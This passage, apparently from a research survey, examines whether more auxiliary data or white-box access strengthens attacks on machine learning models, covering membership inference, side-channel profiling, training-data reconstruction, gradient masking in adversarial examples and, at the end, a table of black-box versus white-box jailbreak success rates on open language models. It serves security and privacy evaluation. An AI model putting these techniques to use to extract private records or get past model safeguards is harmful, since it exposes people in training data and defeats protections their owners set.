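Defenders of the superset argument can reply that a better-informed attacker could keep the old attack as a fallback and compare it with the new one on validation cases. These are cases with known answers that neither attack has learned from. In the 100-feature example, someone with 90 samples could throw away 40 of them and cut the excess error from 10.1 to 1.5.

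In their 1996 textbook, Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi conjectured that no learning method could both approach the lowest possible error on every problem and never get worse on average with more data. Pestov (2021), in *A universally consistent learning rule with a universally monotone error*, disproved this by building such a method for problems with two possible answers. Bousquet, Daniely and colleagues (2022), in *Monotone Learning*, then proved that any learning method for classification can be converted into one whose expected error never rises as the sample grows, whatever the distribution of the data.

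Simple validation doesn't provide this guarantee. Suppose the old classifier is wrong 20% of the time and the new one 30%. If validation mistakenly picks the new one in 5% of cases, the expected error is 20.5%, compared with 20% for keeping the old one. A procedure must sometimes switch to benefit from better classifiers, so its expected error will rise a little whenever the new classifier is worse.

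Bousquet and colleagues solve this by adding random errors to the classifier's answers at small sample sizes and gradually removing them as the sample grows. The improvement from removing them outweighs the occasional bad switch. Random answers would improve a classifier with two possible answers if it was wrong more than half the time, so the procedure first compares the classifier with its exact opposite on sample data and keeps whichever does better.

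The converted method also stays reasonably close to the original. With m samples, its expected error is at most the original method's error at some sample size between m/30 − 1 and m, plus a term proportional to √(log m / m). With 3,000 samples, the first part of that bound could be the original method's error with only 99. The conversion therefore keeps the attack from getting worse with more samples, but may make it less accurate than the original.

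The theorem covers problems with a finite number of possible answers, scored as right or wrong, so it applies to guessing membership but not to the squared error in the least-squares example. The samples must also be drawn independently from the same distribution as the cases used to judge the method. An attacker who practises on one device and attacks another doesn't meet this condition. The theorem also doesn't compare different kinds of information, such as labels and parameters.

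All versions of this reply require the attacker to find out which attack works. Someone with a candidate key can do this easily by testing it on a message whose encrypted form they know. Membership attackers can't check their guesses, so they have to rely on practice models.

In the two-source example, suppose the attacker doesn't know which source is better and chooses the one that gave more correct answers on practice cases, tossing a coin if they tie. With ten practice cases, the attacker picks the worse source about 32% of the time and has an expected success rate of 66.8%. With 100 practice cases, these figures are about 7% and 69.3%. Both success rates are below the 70% of an attacker who has only the first source and doesn't need to choose.

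More practice would bring the rate as close to 70% as the attacker likes, provided the practice cases resemble the real target. If they don't, more practice can make the attacker more confident in the wrong choice. A profiling attacker who validates on the device they measured will pick the attack that suits that device, even if another attack would work better on the target.

### Adversaries who see the data first

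So far, extra information has helped the best possible attack, or at least not hurt it. In one area, however, researchers have proved that extra information can be nearly useless even to the best possible attacker if the defender prepares for it.

In research on statistical algorithms that receive corrupted data, an oblivious adversary has to decide how to corrupt the source of the data before anyone draws a sample. An adaptive adversary sees the sample first and then decides which points to change. With a budget of 1%, for example, the oblivious adversary can replace the source with one that differs from it by at most 1%, and the adaptive adversary can change up to 1% of the points in the sample. The adaptive adversary knows more and is at least as powerful as the oblivious one.

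Blanc and Valiant (2025), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, proved that a defender can remove nearly all of that additional power. Take any algorithm that uses n samples. The defender collects a larger sample of size m, lets the adversary corrupt it, and runs the algorithm on n points chosen at random. The size m has to be at least on the order of

n⁴ (ln d)² / ε⁴,

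where d is the largest number of values that any one point can take after corruption, counting its original value, and must be at least 2. For any yes-or-no test of the output, the best adaptive adversary's success rate against the new procedure is then within ε of the best oblivious adversary's rate against the original algorithm. A random selection of independent draws is itself a set of independent draws, so the oblivious adversary does equally well against both. Against the new procedure, seeing the data therefore raises V by at most ε.

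The result holds for every kind of corruption that fits their framework, including adding points, deleting them and changing labels, as long as both adversaries have matching rules and budgets. But it requires an enormous sample, nearly 5 × 10¹⁵ before any constant factor when n = 1,000, d = 2 and ε = 0.1. That may be far more than necessary, but Blanc and Valiant also proved that the defender sometimes needs many more samples against an adaptive adversary. Suppose the defender must estimate how many different values a source can produce, where the source draws uniformly from an unknown subset of a million possible values and the adversary can delete points. Ignoring logarithmic factors, about 1,000 samples are enough against an oblivious adversary, but the defender needs about a million against an adaptive one.

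The defender also has to change the procedure. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2022) had earlier shown that algorithms that use the data only through estimated averages resist adaptive adversaries nearly as well as oblivious ones without any change. Some other algorithms don't. The paper's example is an algorithm that tosses a fair coin many times and answers "yes" if the number of heads is a multiple of 100. With 10,000 tosses, the answer is "yes" about 1% of the time, and an oblivious adversary who can bias the coin by one percentage point barely affects this. An adaptive adversary who can change 1% of the tosses can count the heads and then turn over up to 100 coins. The nearest multiple of 100 is never more than 50 away, so this adversary can get a "yes" every time.

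## Does more data make an attack stronger?

More data can't lower V, because an attacker can always ignore the extra data. Experiments are needed to show whether it improves the attacks people actually build. Side-channel research is a good place to start, because the attacker's data come in units that a researcher can add or remove.

### Profiling traces and tuning

In a profiled side-channel attack, recordings from the attacker's own device are called profiling traces, and those from the target are called attack traces. Here the attacker trains a neural network on the profiling traces to predict a value that depends on the key, then combines the network's predictions for the attack traces into a ranking of possible keys.

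Picek and colleagues measured how many attack traces an attack needs to bring the guessing entropy below 20; the fewer it needs, the stronger it is. They attacked one byte of the key, which has 256 possible values, so random guessing would put the right value at about position 128 on average.

Picek and colleagues used two versions of ASCAD, a public collection of recordings, called traces, from a small processor. The processor runs a standard cipher with masking, a countermeasure that mixes random values into the computation. One version has 50,000 profiling traces, all made with the same key as the attack traces. The other has 200,000, made with random keys. For each number of profiling traces, they trained 5, 10, 25 or 50 networks with designs picked at random within set ranges, and looked at the best one.

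On the fixed-key version, many networks did better with 35,000 profiling traces than with 45,000. Picek and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the amount of data and the capacity of the networks. It looks like an inversion, but not a very firm one, because they chose new designs for every training run. The networks trained on 45,000 traces therefore differed in design as well as in data, and some of the difference in results may be luck.

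They then tried a network that other researchers had carefully tuned for this dataset. It did best with 30,000 profiling traces, when it needed only one attack trace. No attack can need fewer, so adding more profiling traces couldn't lower that number and only made training slower (in one configuration, the results also showed double descent). A later refinement of the same network succeeded with only 20,000 profiling traces.

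The random-key version was harder to attack, and tuning made a large difference. With 40,000 profiling traces, the best of five fully connected networks needed about 3,100 attack traces, while the best of 50 needed about 1,000. An evaluator who stopped after five networks would have overestimated the number of attack traces needed by a factor of three, and might have blamed a shortage of profiling data. Picek and colleagues found that, for these networks, trying more designs mattered more than adding traces.

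Convolutional networks, which look for local patterns in a trace, have more design choices and are harder to tune. On the random-key version, they improved as Picek and colleagues increased both the number of traces and the number of designs. Across the experiments, the simpler fully connected networks did better when there were few profiling traces. So the amount of data affects both how well each attack does and which one is best.

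These results make it hard to isolate the effect of data. Doubling the traces may gain an attacker nothing if they keep a network chosen for the smaller set, but may gain them a lot if they also search again for a good design. A real attacker may gain less from that search than the evaluator did. In the procedure Picek and colleagues describe, the evaluator scores each network on test traces whose key the evaluator already knows. Someone attacking an unknown key has to choose a network by its results on their own device.

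### How many reference samples an attacker needs

In membership inference, the attacker's data are usually reference samples, records from the same population as the training data. The attacker uses them to learn what a typical record looks like and then judge whether the model's response to a particular record is unusual. In *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing*, Haghifam, Smith and Ullman (2025) asked how many such samples a successful attack needs.

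The "model" in this study is just a published average. The data owner averages n records, each with d numerical attributes and drawn from a normal distribution, then adds random noise and publishes the result. The number ρ is the standard deviation of the noise divided by that of the population. If people's heights have a standard deviation of 10 cm, for example, ρ = 0.1 means noise with a standard deviation of 1 cm.

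Suppose first that the attacker knows the population exactly. *A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks* (Gaucher, Linder and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack for this case. The attacker subtracts the population mean from the published average and from the target's record, multiplies the two differences attribute by attribute, and adds up the products. The paper's version also caps the size of the first difference, mainly to simplify the proof. The sum is a score, and a high score suggests membership.

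To see why, take attributes that are uncorrelated and have a standard deviation of 1. A non-member's record has nothing to do with the errors in the published average, so the expected score is 0. A member's record makes up 1/n of the average. Its squared deviations from the mean add up to about d, so the expected score is about d/n. In both cases, the score has a standard deviation of about √(d(1/n + ρ²)). Dividing the member's expected score by the standard deviation gives

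√(d / (n + n²ρ²)).

The attack therefore starts to work when d reaches about n + n²ρ². Haghifam and colleagues note that when d is well below that, no attack succeeds, even with full knowledge of the population.

With n = 1,000 and ρ = 0.1, the threshold is 1,000 + 1,000,000 × 0.01 = 11,000 attributes. With that many attributes, members score 11 on average, non-members score 0, and the standard deviation is also 11. An attacker who answers "member" whenever the score is above 5.5 is right about 69% of the time.

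Now suppose the attacker has only reference samples. If they already know the covariance, meaning how much each attribute varies and how the attributes vary together, they need the samples only to estimate the mean. This takes on the order of 1/ρ² samples, or n if that is smaller, which comes to about 100 in the example. The average of 100 samples is off by about a tenth of a standard deviation in each attribute, roughly the size of the noise the owner added. A more precise estimate would help a little, but the owner's noise would remain.

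An attacker who doesn't know the covariance of the attributes needs far more samples. Income, rent and spending tend to rise together, so someone who is unusual in all three provides less evidence than someone who is unusual in three unrelated ways. An attack that ignores these correlations counts the same evidence several times. With 11,000 attributes, about 60 million pairs might be correlated. The straightforward attack estimates the whole covariance, which takes a number of samples on the order of d, the number of attributes.

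Haghifam and colleagues proved that no attack can do much better near the threshold. Whenever a fully informed attacker could succeed, an attacker who doesn't know the covariance needs at least on the order of n + n²ρ² samples. Ignoring constant factors, that is 11,000 samples in the example, 11 times as many as the owner had. With ρ close to 1, the number would be about a million.

The result covers any attack meant to flag at least 51% of members and at most 49% of non-members, which is an undemanding definition of success. Extra attributes don't reduce the number of samples required, though they do when the covariance is known. By the formula that Haghifam and colleagues give for that case, an attacker with 100 samples needs records with about 21,000 attributes, and one with 10 samples needs about 111,000.

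### Why an attack stops improving

Haghifam and colleagues also explain why common membership attacks would miss the advantage that extra samples can give. These attacks compute a score from the model and the target record, and use the reference samples only to decide how high the score must be for the record to count as a member. A typical attack trains a few reference models to imitate the target model and measures how they score records outside their training data. Each reference model is trained on n samples, and attackers often train several on overlapping sets drawn from a pool of 2n. More samples don't help once the cutoff is accurate, so for attacks of this form, on the order of n samples are as good as knowing the whole population.

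An attack could instead use the samples to improve the score itself, for example by adjusting it for correlations between attributes. In the averaging problem, doing this turns a failing attack into a successful one.

Suppose an evaluator tests a standard attack on the example with 2,000, 20,000 and 50,000 reference samples, and it does no better than chance each time. The published average might be safe from anyone with only 2,000 samples, because no attack can succeed against all such populations with so few. But a better attack could work with 50,000, so the standard attack's failure at that size would reflect its own limits rather than how vulnerable the target is. Haghifam and colleagues warn that privacy audits based on existing attacks may underestimate the risk for this reason.

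Both sides of the dispute can find support here. V rises sharply when the attacker gets enough data, as the superset argument allows, but an attacker using the usual tools would gain almost nothing from the same data.

The theorem is about averages, however, and nobody has shown that neural networks behave the same way. Its noise has the same correlations as the population, which the attacker doesn't know. The proof rules out an attack that works across many combinations of population and noise, but it doesn't identify a single method of publishing that resists every attacker with few samples. When records have many more attributes than the threshold requires, the straightforward attack also uses more samples than the proven minimum. Haghifam and colleagues cite settings in which attacks of the standard form are exactly optimal, and they mention one existing method, based on regression, that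 could in principle use more than n samples.

Many early membership attacks on pretrained language models did little better than guessing, which could have meant either that the models revealed little or that the attacks were poor. Most of those attacks avoided training reference models, because doing so at that scale takes a lot of computation. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran a stronger attack, LiRA, in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. LiRA trains some reference models with the record in question and others without it, then checks which group the target model resembles more closely. Their models had between 10 million and one billion parameters, and they trained the reference models on more than 20 billion tokens of web text (a token is a word or part of one).

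The researchers scored the attack by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen member above a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. LiRA succeeded, so the earlier failures were partly due to the attacks used. But its AUC stayed below 0.7 in the settings the researchers considered practical. The AUC it reached is a lower bound on what an attacker with the same data could achieve. The attack also required a great deal of computing, so an attacker who obtained the text but lacked the computing power for the training runs would not get the same benefit.

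### When ten records do as well as a hundred

In *A Bayesian Approach to Membership Inference for Statistical Release*, Oakley, Stites and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that does use correlations in its score. An organisation publishes the share of people in a private dataset who have each of several yes-or-no attributes. The attacker has someone's record and wants to know whether it is in the dataset. A government department might be in the attacker's position if it held its own sample of the population that another department's census covers.

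Oakley and colleagues describe the population with a Bayesian network, which consists of tables of probabilities and a diagram showing which attributes depend directly on which others. Their strong attacker knows the entire network. The weak attacker knows the diagram but has to estimate the probabilities from reference records. The weakest attacker has only the reference records and has to learn the diagram too. These settings are nested, since anyone who knows the full network can generate as many reference records as they like.

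The Bayesian attack calculates the odds of membership from the network and the published shares. Oakley and colleagues compared it with a standard likelihood-ratio attack that treats the attributes as independent. On Asia, a widely used test network with eight variables, the average AUCs were:

| Attacker | Reference records | Bayesian attack | Likelihood-ratio attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | none needed | 0.763 | 0.652 |
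| Weak | 10 | 0.773 | 0.699 |
| Weak | 100 | 0.773 | 0.691 |
| Weakest | 10 | 0.770 | 0.689 |
| Weakest | 100 | 0.768 | 0.683 |

Neither going from 10 records to 100 nor knowing the diagram made a visible difference to the Bayesian attack. The strong attacker appears to have done slightly worse than the others, but this is almost certainly chance. The three attackers differ by at most 0.01, and each figure is an average over 40 private datasets with a standard deviation of about 0.11, which gives a standard error of nearly 0.02. Also, with the true network, the Bayesian attack calculates the exact odds, and no attack that relies on estimates can beat that on average.

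The likelihood-ratio attack has no such guarantee when attributes are correlated, so more information could actually make it weaker. It scored 0.652 with the exact population averages and 0.699 with averages estimated from ten records. But that gap is only about one and a half standard errors, and on another test network, which models the causes and symptoms of cancer, it scored 0.710 in both cases.

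The attacker's method mattered more than the number of records. With the same ten records and no other knowledge of the population, the Bayesian attack reached 0.770 and the likelihood-ratio attack 0.689. The Bayesian attack's advantage depends on the population. On a network based on a survey, the two attacks did about equally well.

The table shows that ten reference records were enough against tiny private datasets, not that ten are generally enough. The private datasets were tiny because the calculation becomes slow as they grow and because Oakley and colleagues chose to have fewer records than attributes. Asia's eight variables become 16 attributes once each possible answer has its own column, so each private dataset had at most 15 records. Even the smallest reference set was therefore close to the size of the private dataset or larger. Adding more reference records helped the attack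 little, but the experiment doesn't show how the attack would do with only two or three, or how many it would need against a dataset of 100,000 people.

Oakley and colleagues also give an example in which acting on a wrong guess about the population is worse than ignoring its structure. In an artificial population, half of the attributes are copies of each other, and which half it is varies. An attacker who identifies the copies and ignores the duplicates does much better than one who treats all the attributes as independent. An attacker who picks the wrong half discards the useful attributes, keeps the copies, and does worse than a coin toss.

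### Better data instead of more data

An attacker can also have a better kind of data, and the clearest case is having some of the actual training data. In *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning*, Abascal, Berrios and colleagues (2025) studied models that learn several tasks at once. These models have a shared part that turns each input into a list of numbers, and a separate part for each task that uses those numbers. For example, a task might be to recognise what is in one person's photographs, and the attacker tries to tell whether that person's photographs were in the training data.

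Abascal and colleagues studied two attackers. One has a person's photographs that were used in training, and the other has different photographs from the same person. Both send their photographs to the shared part of the model and look for relationships among the lists of numbers it returns, since inputs from the same task tend to produce related outputs. Both can succeed, but the attacker with the training photographs has a sizeable advantage. The researchers found this in experiments with images and text, and proved it for a simplified problem involving averages. Neither set of photographs includes the other, so the superset argument doesn't predict this result. The advantage arises because a model responds differently to the exact examples it learned from.

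In *SoK: Data Reconstruction Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how less precise knowledge affects attacks that try to recover a model's training images. They compared ten attacks, keeping the size of the attacker's image collection fixed and changing where the images came from. For a model trained on celebrity faces, for instance, they gave the attacker pictures from a different collection of faces instead of other pictures from the collection used for training.

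The main measure was Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which uses a standard image-recognition network to compare the reconstructed images with the real ones. A lower score is better. The most successful attacks train an image generator on the attacker's collection, then search for generated images that the target model confidently assigns to a chosen class. These attacks did moderately worse with images from a different collection, so data closer to the training data helped, but an exact match wasn't necessary.

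An attack called Inv-Alignment seemed to work better with worse data. It trains a network to turn the target model's outputs back into images. Its FID, where lower is better, was 330.31 with auxiliary images from a different distribution than the target model's training data and 357.91 with images from the same distribution.

The difference is too small to rely on. In the same study, Inv-Alignment's FID on face models ranged from about 230 to 362 depending on how many faces the owner trained on, with no steady trend. The two scores also may not come from the same target. The mismatched images were from CIFAR-100, which Wen and colleagues paired with a model trained on CIFAR-10, but they also report 357.91 for a model trained on 20,000 faces. FID is also a poor guide to reconstructions of this quality. Inv-Alignment produced recognisable faces, yet it scored worse than another attack whose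 images were often hard to make out.

Another of their experiments is better evidence that Inv-Alignment makes poor use of its data. Wen and colleagues trained a model on a mixture of ordinary images and images with a black square in one corner, and gave the attacker both kinds. The square never appeared in the reconstructions, though it should have been easy to reproduce. A better collection of images may make little difference to an attack like this, because the attack doesn't use what the collection contains.

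### When the owner has more data

So far, the attacker has been the one with more data. When the owner has more data, the training records are usually harder to attack, because each record has less influence on the result. In the averaging problem, a member's expected score is d/n, which shrinks as n grows. Oakley and colleagues found that all their attacks worked less well as the private dataset grew. An attack can therefore become less effective from one year to the next even if the attacker's reference set grows, because the owner's dataset has grown faster.

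Wen and colleagues found that whether more data appears to strengthen an attack can depend on how researchers score it. When they increased the number of faces used to train a model from 1,000 to 20,000, the FID of one generator-based attack improved from about 128 to 85. They also showed GPT-4o, a language model that can interpret images, 1,000 original faces, each with six reconstructions from models trained on different numbers of faces, and asked which reconstruction looked most like the original. The reconstruction from the smallest training set won a majority of repeated votes for 325 of the faces, and the one from the largest did so for 68.

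A larger training set led to reconstructions that were more like the collection as a whole but less like particular people in it. The second result matters more for individual privacy. The same change in data can make an attack look stronger or weaker, depending on which kind of similarity a researcher measures.

### Guessing without the model

More auxiliary data may also help an attacker who never uses the model. In attribute inference, the attacker knows part of a person's record and tries to fill in a missing sensitive value, such as a diagnosis. Someone with enough similar records can often guess that value well from age, sex and other known attributes, which statisticians call imputation.

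*Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) compared attribute inference attacks with imputation by someone who had the same data but no access to the model. It found that earlier attacks revealed no more than imputation did, and that attacks using only the model's outputs rarely revealed anything that could not be inferred from the data alone. However, some attacks that used the model's parameters identified sensitive values that imputation missed.

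If an attribute inference attack succeeds more often after the attacker gets more data, the model may not have contributed to the improvement. A fair test also gives the extra data to an imputer, which guesses the attribute without using the model. If the success rates of the attack and the imputation both rise from 70% to 80%, the attacker is more dangerous, but could guess just as accurately without the model.

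Membership inference doesn't have this problem when a fair coin decides whether the record is a member. The baseline stays at 50% however many reference samples the attacker has, so any improvement from extra data must come from using the model's output better. Reconstruction does have the problem, because a generator trained on a large collection of faces can produce realistic faces without using the target model. Wen and colleagues argue that their generator-based attacks do more than this, since they still worked fairly well with images from a different collection. A more direct check would be to score the generator's faces before the search begins and count only the improvement that the target model makes possible.

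## Does access to the model's internals make an attack stronger?

An attacker who has a classifier's parameters can calculate how each small change to an image would affect the loss, the measure of how wrong the model is. The result, called the gradient, has one number for every colour value in the image. Its sign shows whether raising that value makes the model more wrong or less, and its size shows how quickly. A standard white-box attack repeats one step many times:

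new image = clip(old image + α × sign of the gradient).

Here α is a small step size, and clipping brings every value back within the permitted change.

An attacker who sees only scores can estimate the gradient by nudging each input value up and down and comparing the scores. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a full estimate takes about 300,000 queries for each step. Practical attacks save queries by testing fewer directions, which makes the estimate rougher. An attacker who sees only labels can start from an image that the model already gets wrong and move it gradually towards the original, keeping only the moves after which the model is still wrong. Carlini and colleagues note that this method often finds changes about as small as those found by the best white-box attacks, but needs many more queries.

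An attacker who knows the model's parameters needs fewer queries. This knowledge raises the success rate only if the attacker would otherwise run out of queries, or if the gradient leads to errors that other methods miss. Some defences make the gradient useless for finding errors.

### Masked gradients

A defence masks gradients when it makes them useless to an attack without removing the adversarial examples. Suppose a classifier with two possible answers gives the right one an internal score 5 points higher than the wrong one, and converts that gap into a 99.3% probability for the right answer. The owner then multiplies all internal scores by 1,000. The classifier's answers stay the same, so every adversarial example still works. But the probability of the wrong answer falls to about e^(−5000), which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient also comes out as zero, so the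 standard attack never changes the input.

An attack that uses the scores fails too, because the scores are 100% and 0% for nearly every similar image. The label-only attack works exactly as before. If someone tried one ready-made attack of each kind, the one that uses the least information would do best. But an attacker with the parameters could divide the internal scores by 1,000 and get the gradient back.

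Training can mask gradients without anyone intending it. In adversarial training, the owner attacks the model during training and teaches it the right answers for the altered images. If the owner uses a weak attack that takes only one step, the model's gradient may end up pointing in a direction that doesn't help an attacker, even though adversarial examples still exist nearby. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2018) found that examples built on a different model fooled a model trained this way more often than examples built from its own gradient.

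This is why Carlini and colleagues treat an inversion as strong evidence of a fault in the white-box attack. They expect the pattern to hold for individual images as well as on average, so there should be very few images on which a gradient-free attack succeeds and a gradient-based one fails. They also recommend trying a transfer attack, which doesn't use the defended model's gradient. The test can mislead, because defences that add randomness can defeat gradient-free attacks and make white-box access look more valuable than it is.

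*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed that attackers could recover useful gradients by using a different loss. According to Carlini and colleagues, the three researchers spent five times as long rebuilding the defences they studied as testing them. A real attacker who stole a working copy could skip the rebuilding.

The evaluators' interpretation of these inversions doesn't refute the sceptics, because an attacker who ran the standard attack on a masked model would have failed despite knowing more. But this kind of failure lasts only until someone adapts the attack. Anyone with the parameters can then use the adapted version, so a forecast based on the original inversion would soon be out of date.

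### Published attacks on image classifiers

Fenaux and Kerschbaum compared attacks, all published from 2022 onwards, on ImageNet models without defences. The best transfer attack made models misclassify 93.5% of images, a label-only attack 99.5%, and a score-reading attack 98.5%. Attacks that used the model's parameters ranged from 95.6% to 100%. The 95.6% is probably a misprint, since the detailed results for the same attack give 98.6%. If so, the lowest figure for attacks that used the parameters is 97.1%.

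On ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, the label-only attack reached 99.4%, higher than the two white-box attacks at 97.1% and 98.6%. This difference could come entirely from the limits set on each attack. The label-only attack had a limit on the total size of its changes, while the white-box attacks had a limit on the change to each pixel, and no conversion between these limits is fair for every image.

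The results are also close to the maximum. An attack using only labels already causes errors on 99.5% of images, so access to the parameters can add at most half a percentage point. Even so, small differences in this range can mean large differences in how often attacks fail. The best transfer attack failed on 6.5% of images, thirteen times the label-only attack's 0.5%. The success rates also include images the models got wrong without any attack, about a quarter of the total.

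The transfer attackers couldn't query the target, but they had its actual training data and knew how its owner had trained it. The label-only attacker had neither advantage. Since neither attacker's information includes all of the other's, we can learn little from the ordering about how much access alone helps.

Four of the papers tested both a transfer version and a white-box version of their own attack, which makes for a somewhat better comparison:

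| Attack | Transfer version | Version with parameters |
|---|---|---|
| BIA | 93.5% | 97.8% |
| ATA | 79.7% | 100% |
| LGV | 72.4% | 97.1% |
| SSAH | 19.1% | 98.6% |

The version with access to the parameters did better every time. The gaps are only rough estimates, because none of the papers used the same target models for both versions. The three strongest transfer attacks had the same kinds of information, yet their averages differ by 21 points. On Inception-v3, LGV reached 45.4% and BIA 85.8%. Both the method and the permitted change can therefore matter as much as access.

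Access to the parameters could improve an attack more when the model is defended. On CIFAR-10, two white-box attacks averaged 42.1% and 41.7% against the same 12 defended models, which misclassified 12.5% of unaltered images. A transfer attack did about as well against five other defended models. The five results Fenaux and Kerschbaum list for it average 42.5%, although they report the average as 47.5%.

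Even that tie is misleading, because four of the five models used the same defence, the ensemble training that Tramèr and colleagues had proposed. The fifth used adversarial training against a stronger attack with many steps, and the transfer attack raised its error rate by only 8.7 points, from 12.9% to 21.6%. The white-box attacks raised the average error rate of their 12 targets by about 30 points. The models differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that access to the parameters matters more when the defence is good.

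A white-box attack can also gain little from access to the model's parameters. SSAH caused errors on 99.96% of images on undefended CIFAR-10 models. On one well-defended model, its error rate was only 21.3%, while the other two white-box attacks reached about 47% on what appears to be the same model. An evaluator who tried only SSAH would have concluded that access to the parameters barely helped against that model.

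### Hitting an exact target

To fool an image classifier, an attacker only has to alter the image enough to change its label. Some goals require more precision. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) attacked models that predict a probability distribution over possible values. Their attacker alters the input to move the average prediction to a chosen value or to change the whole distribution.

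In one experiment the model was a weighted sum of two features. The better-informed attacker knew the model exactly, while the less-informed one had a different sample from the same source and started from different assumptions about the weights. When the attackers could make only small changes, they moved the average about equally well. Beyond a change of about 0.3, the less-informed attacker did clearly worse.

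That is also roughly where the better-informed attacker could reach the chosen value. A likely explanation is that both attackers push as far as they can in nearly the same direction until then. After that they have to stop at the right point, and a small error in the weights makes the less-informed attacker miss.

Arce and colleagues then had both attackers try to quadruple the prediction's variance, a measure of its uncertainty, without changing its average. They found no attack that worked for the less-informed attacker, however large a change they allowed. The model's uncertainty depends partly on where its own training points lie, which the attacker can't learn from a different sample. This failed search doesn't prove that a better method would also fail.

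On real data, lacking information cost less. Here the target was a small neural network that predicts the quality of wine from 11 measurements, and the attacker wanted to raise a wine's estimated value from about 1.4 to 3. These were the results at the largest reported change:

| What the attacker lacked | Typical remaining distance from 3 |
|---|---|
| The network's architecture | almost the same as with full knowledge |
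| The four least informative measurements | 0.43 |
| Two-thirds of the training data | 0.73 |
| The four most informative measurements | 1.36 |

The last attacker closed only about 15% of the starting distance of about 1.6, though Arce and colleagues call it reasonably effective. Success depended heavily on knowing which measurements to change and hardly at all on knowing the architecture.

When the goal was to change the whole distribution, an attacker who knew only the seven most informative measurements did better than a fully informed attacker for small changes. However, each result is an average over only four runs. If the effect is real, the extra measurements may have made the search harder, and a fully informed attacker could ignore them.

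### What the parameters add to the loss

*White-box vs Black-box* (Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues, 2019) argues that the best membership inference attack needs only one number from the model, its loss on the record in question. Anyone can calculate this loss from the score the model gives to the correct answer.

The argument rests on an assumption about training. Suppose that training is random and ends at a particular set of parameters with a probability proportional to

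e^(−total loss on the training records).

Suppose also that the attacker knows all the training records except whether one record, z, was among them. Adding z to the training data multiplies the probability of each set of parameters by e^(−loss on z), after which all the probabilities need rescaling to add up to 1. For the usual classification loss, e^(−loss on z) is simply p, the probability that the model gives to the correct answer for z. The parameters are therefore more likely with z in the training data than without it by a factor of

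p / (average p among models trained without z).

If the target gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 and models trained without z give it 0.6 on average, the factor is 1.5. Starting from even odds, the chance that z is a member is 1.5 / 2.5, or 60%. Two models with the same p provide the same evidence about z, however much their parameters differ. Under this assumption, V is the same whether the attacker has scores or parameters. With either kind of access, the attacker still has to estimate the average, which usually means training practice models on auxiliary data.

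*Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* (Suri, Zhang and Evans, 2024) challenges the assumption. Owners normally train models with stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters using a few records at a time. This doesn't generally produce the probabilities that the argument requires, and when it doesn't, the parameters can reveal more than the loss.

For example, suppose the model is a pair of averages over 100 records, and its loss on a record is the squared distance between the record and the averages. The true averages are both 0.1 if the data include the record in question, (10, 10), and both 0 if they don't. Training adds random error with a standard deviation of 1 to the first average and 0.01 to the second.

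Membership lowers the loss by about 4, but error in the first average makes the loss vary with a standard deviation of about 20, so an attacker who sees only the loss on this record guesses correctly about 54% of the time. An attacker who sees both averages can ignore the first and check whether the second is closer to 0 or to 0.1. The halfway point is five standard deviations from each, so this attacker is almost never wrong. The assumption behind the first argument excludes this case, because under that assumption the errors in the two averages would be equally large.

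However, a black-box attacker may be able to get more than one loss. In this example, the losses on (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are enough to work out both averages exactly. A large neural network has far too many parameters for this method, but queries about other inputs may still reveal some information that the loss on one record doesn't. Whether an attacker gains more from the parameters than from black-box access therefore depends partly on how many queries the attacker can make.

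Queries can also make up for missing scores. The label-only attack of Choquette-Choo and colleagues used them this way to get past MemGuard. Models tend to be more confident about images that are farther from the point where the predicted label changes, so an attack can use that distance in place of a hidden score. With enough queries, the label-only attack did as well as one that used the model's parameters to measure the same distance.

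That result shows only that two ways of measuring the same quantity work equally well, so it doesn't rule out an attack that makes better use of the model's parameters. Jayaraman and Evans found attribute inference attacks that worked better with access to the parameters.

### Recovering training images

Not all reconstruction attacks can use the model's parameters. Of the eight attacks that Wen and colleagues tested on models with a fixed training set, only Inv-Alignment works from outputs alone. With a copy of the parameters, an attacker using Inv-Alignment would need fewer queries but would get the same reconstructions.

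Other attacks rely on information that no single output contains. Many image models store averages and variances of their internal signals from training, and the DeepInversion attack searches for images that reproduce those statistics. Another attack, Bias-Rec, uses a mathematical result about certain networks that choose between two answers. Under idealised training, these networks' parameters are weighted sums of terms that each come from one training record, and the attack tries to recover the records from the parameters.

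Having the parameters doesn't guarantee a good picture, though. MI-Face, the earliest of the attacks, adjusts an image until the model confidently assigns it to a chosen person. Many unrealistic images can meet that condition, so the result depends heavily on the starting image. The generator-based attacks also use the parameters but restrict the search to realistic faces. They need auxiliary data to do this, so an attacker with only the parameters couldn't run them.

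Wen and colleagues suggest that testing outputs-only access and full access sets limits for every level in between. This follows from the superset argument for the best possible attacks, as long as the settings are nested. It doesn't follow for the ten attacks they ran, because someone with partial access might find a method that beats all of them.

### Language models

*SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares black-box and white-box jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get harmful answers from a language model despite its safeguards. The researchers ran 16 black-box attacks, which need only the model's answers, and four white-box attacks, which need its parameters. They used the same 100 harmful requests each time, on five models whose parameters anyone can download. Another language model judged whether each answer was harmful.

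| Model | No attack | Black-box average | White-box average | Best black-box | Best white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 55.2% | 24.8% | 48.3% | 71.0% | 81.1% |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 52.0% | 46.4% | 47.0% | 85.0% | 96.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.0% | 39.4% | 55.0% | 90.0% | 98.0% |
| Phi-4-instruct | 18.0% | 29.5% | 30.4% | 80.0% | 81.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0% | 44.0% | 30.7% | 97.0% | 78.0% |

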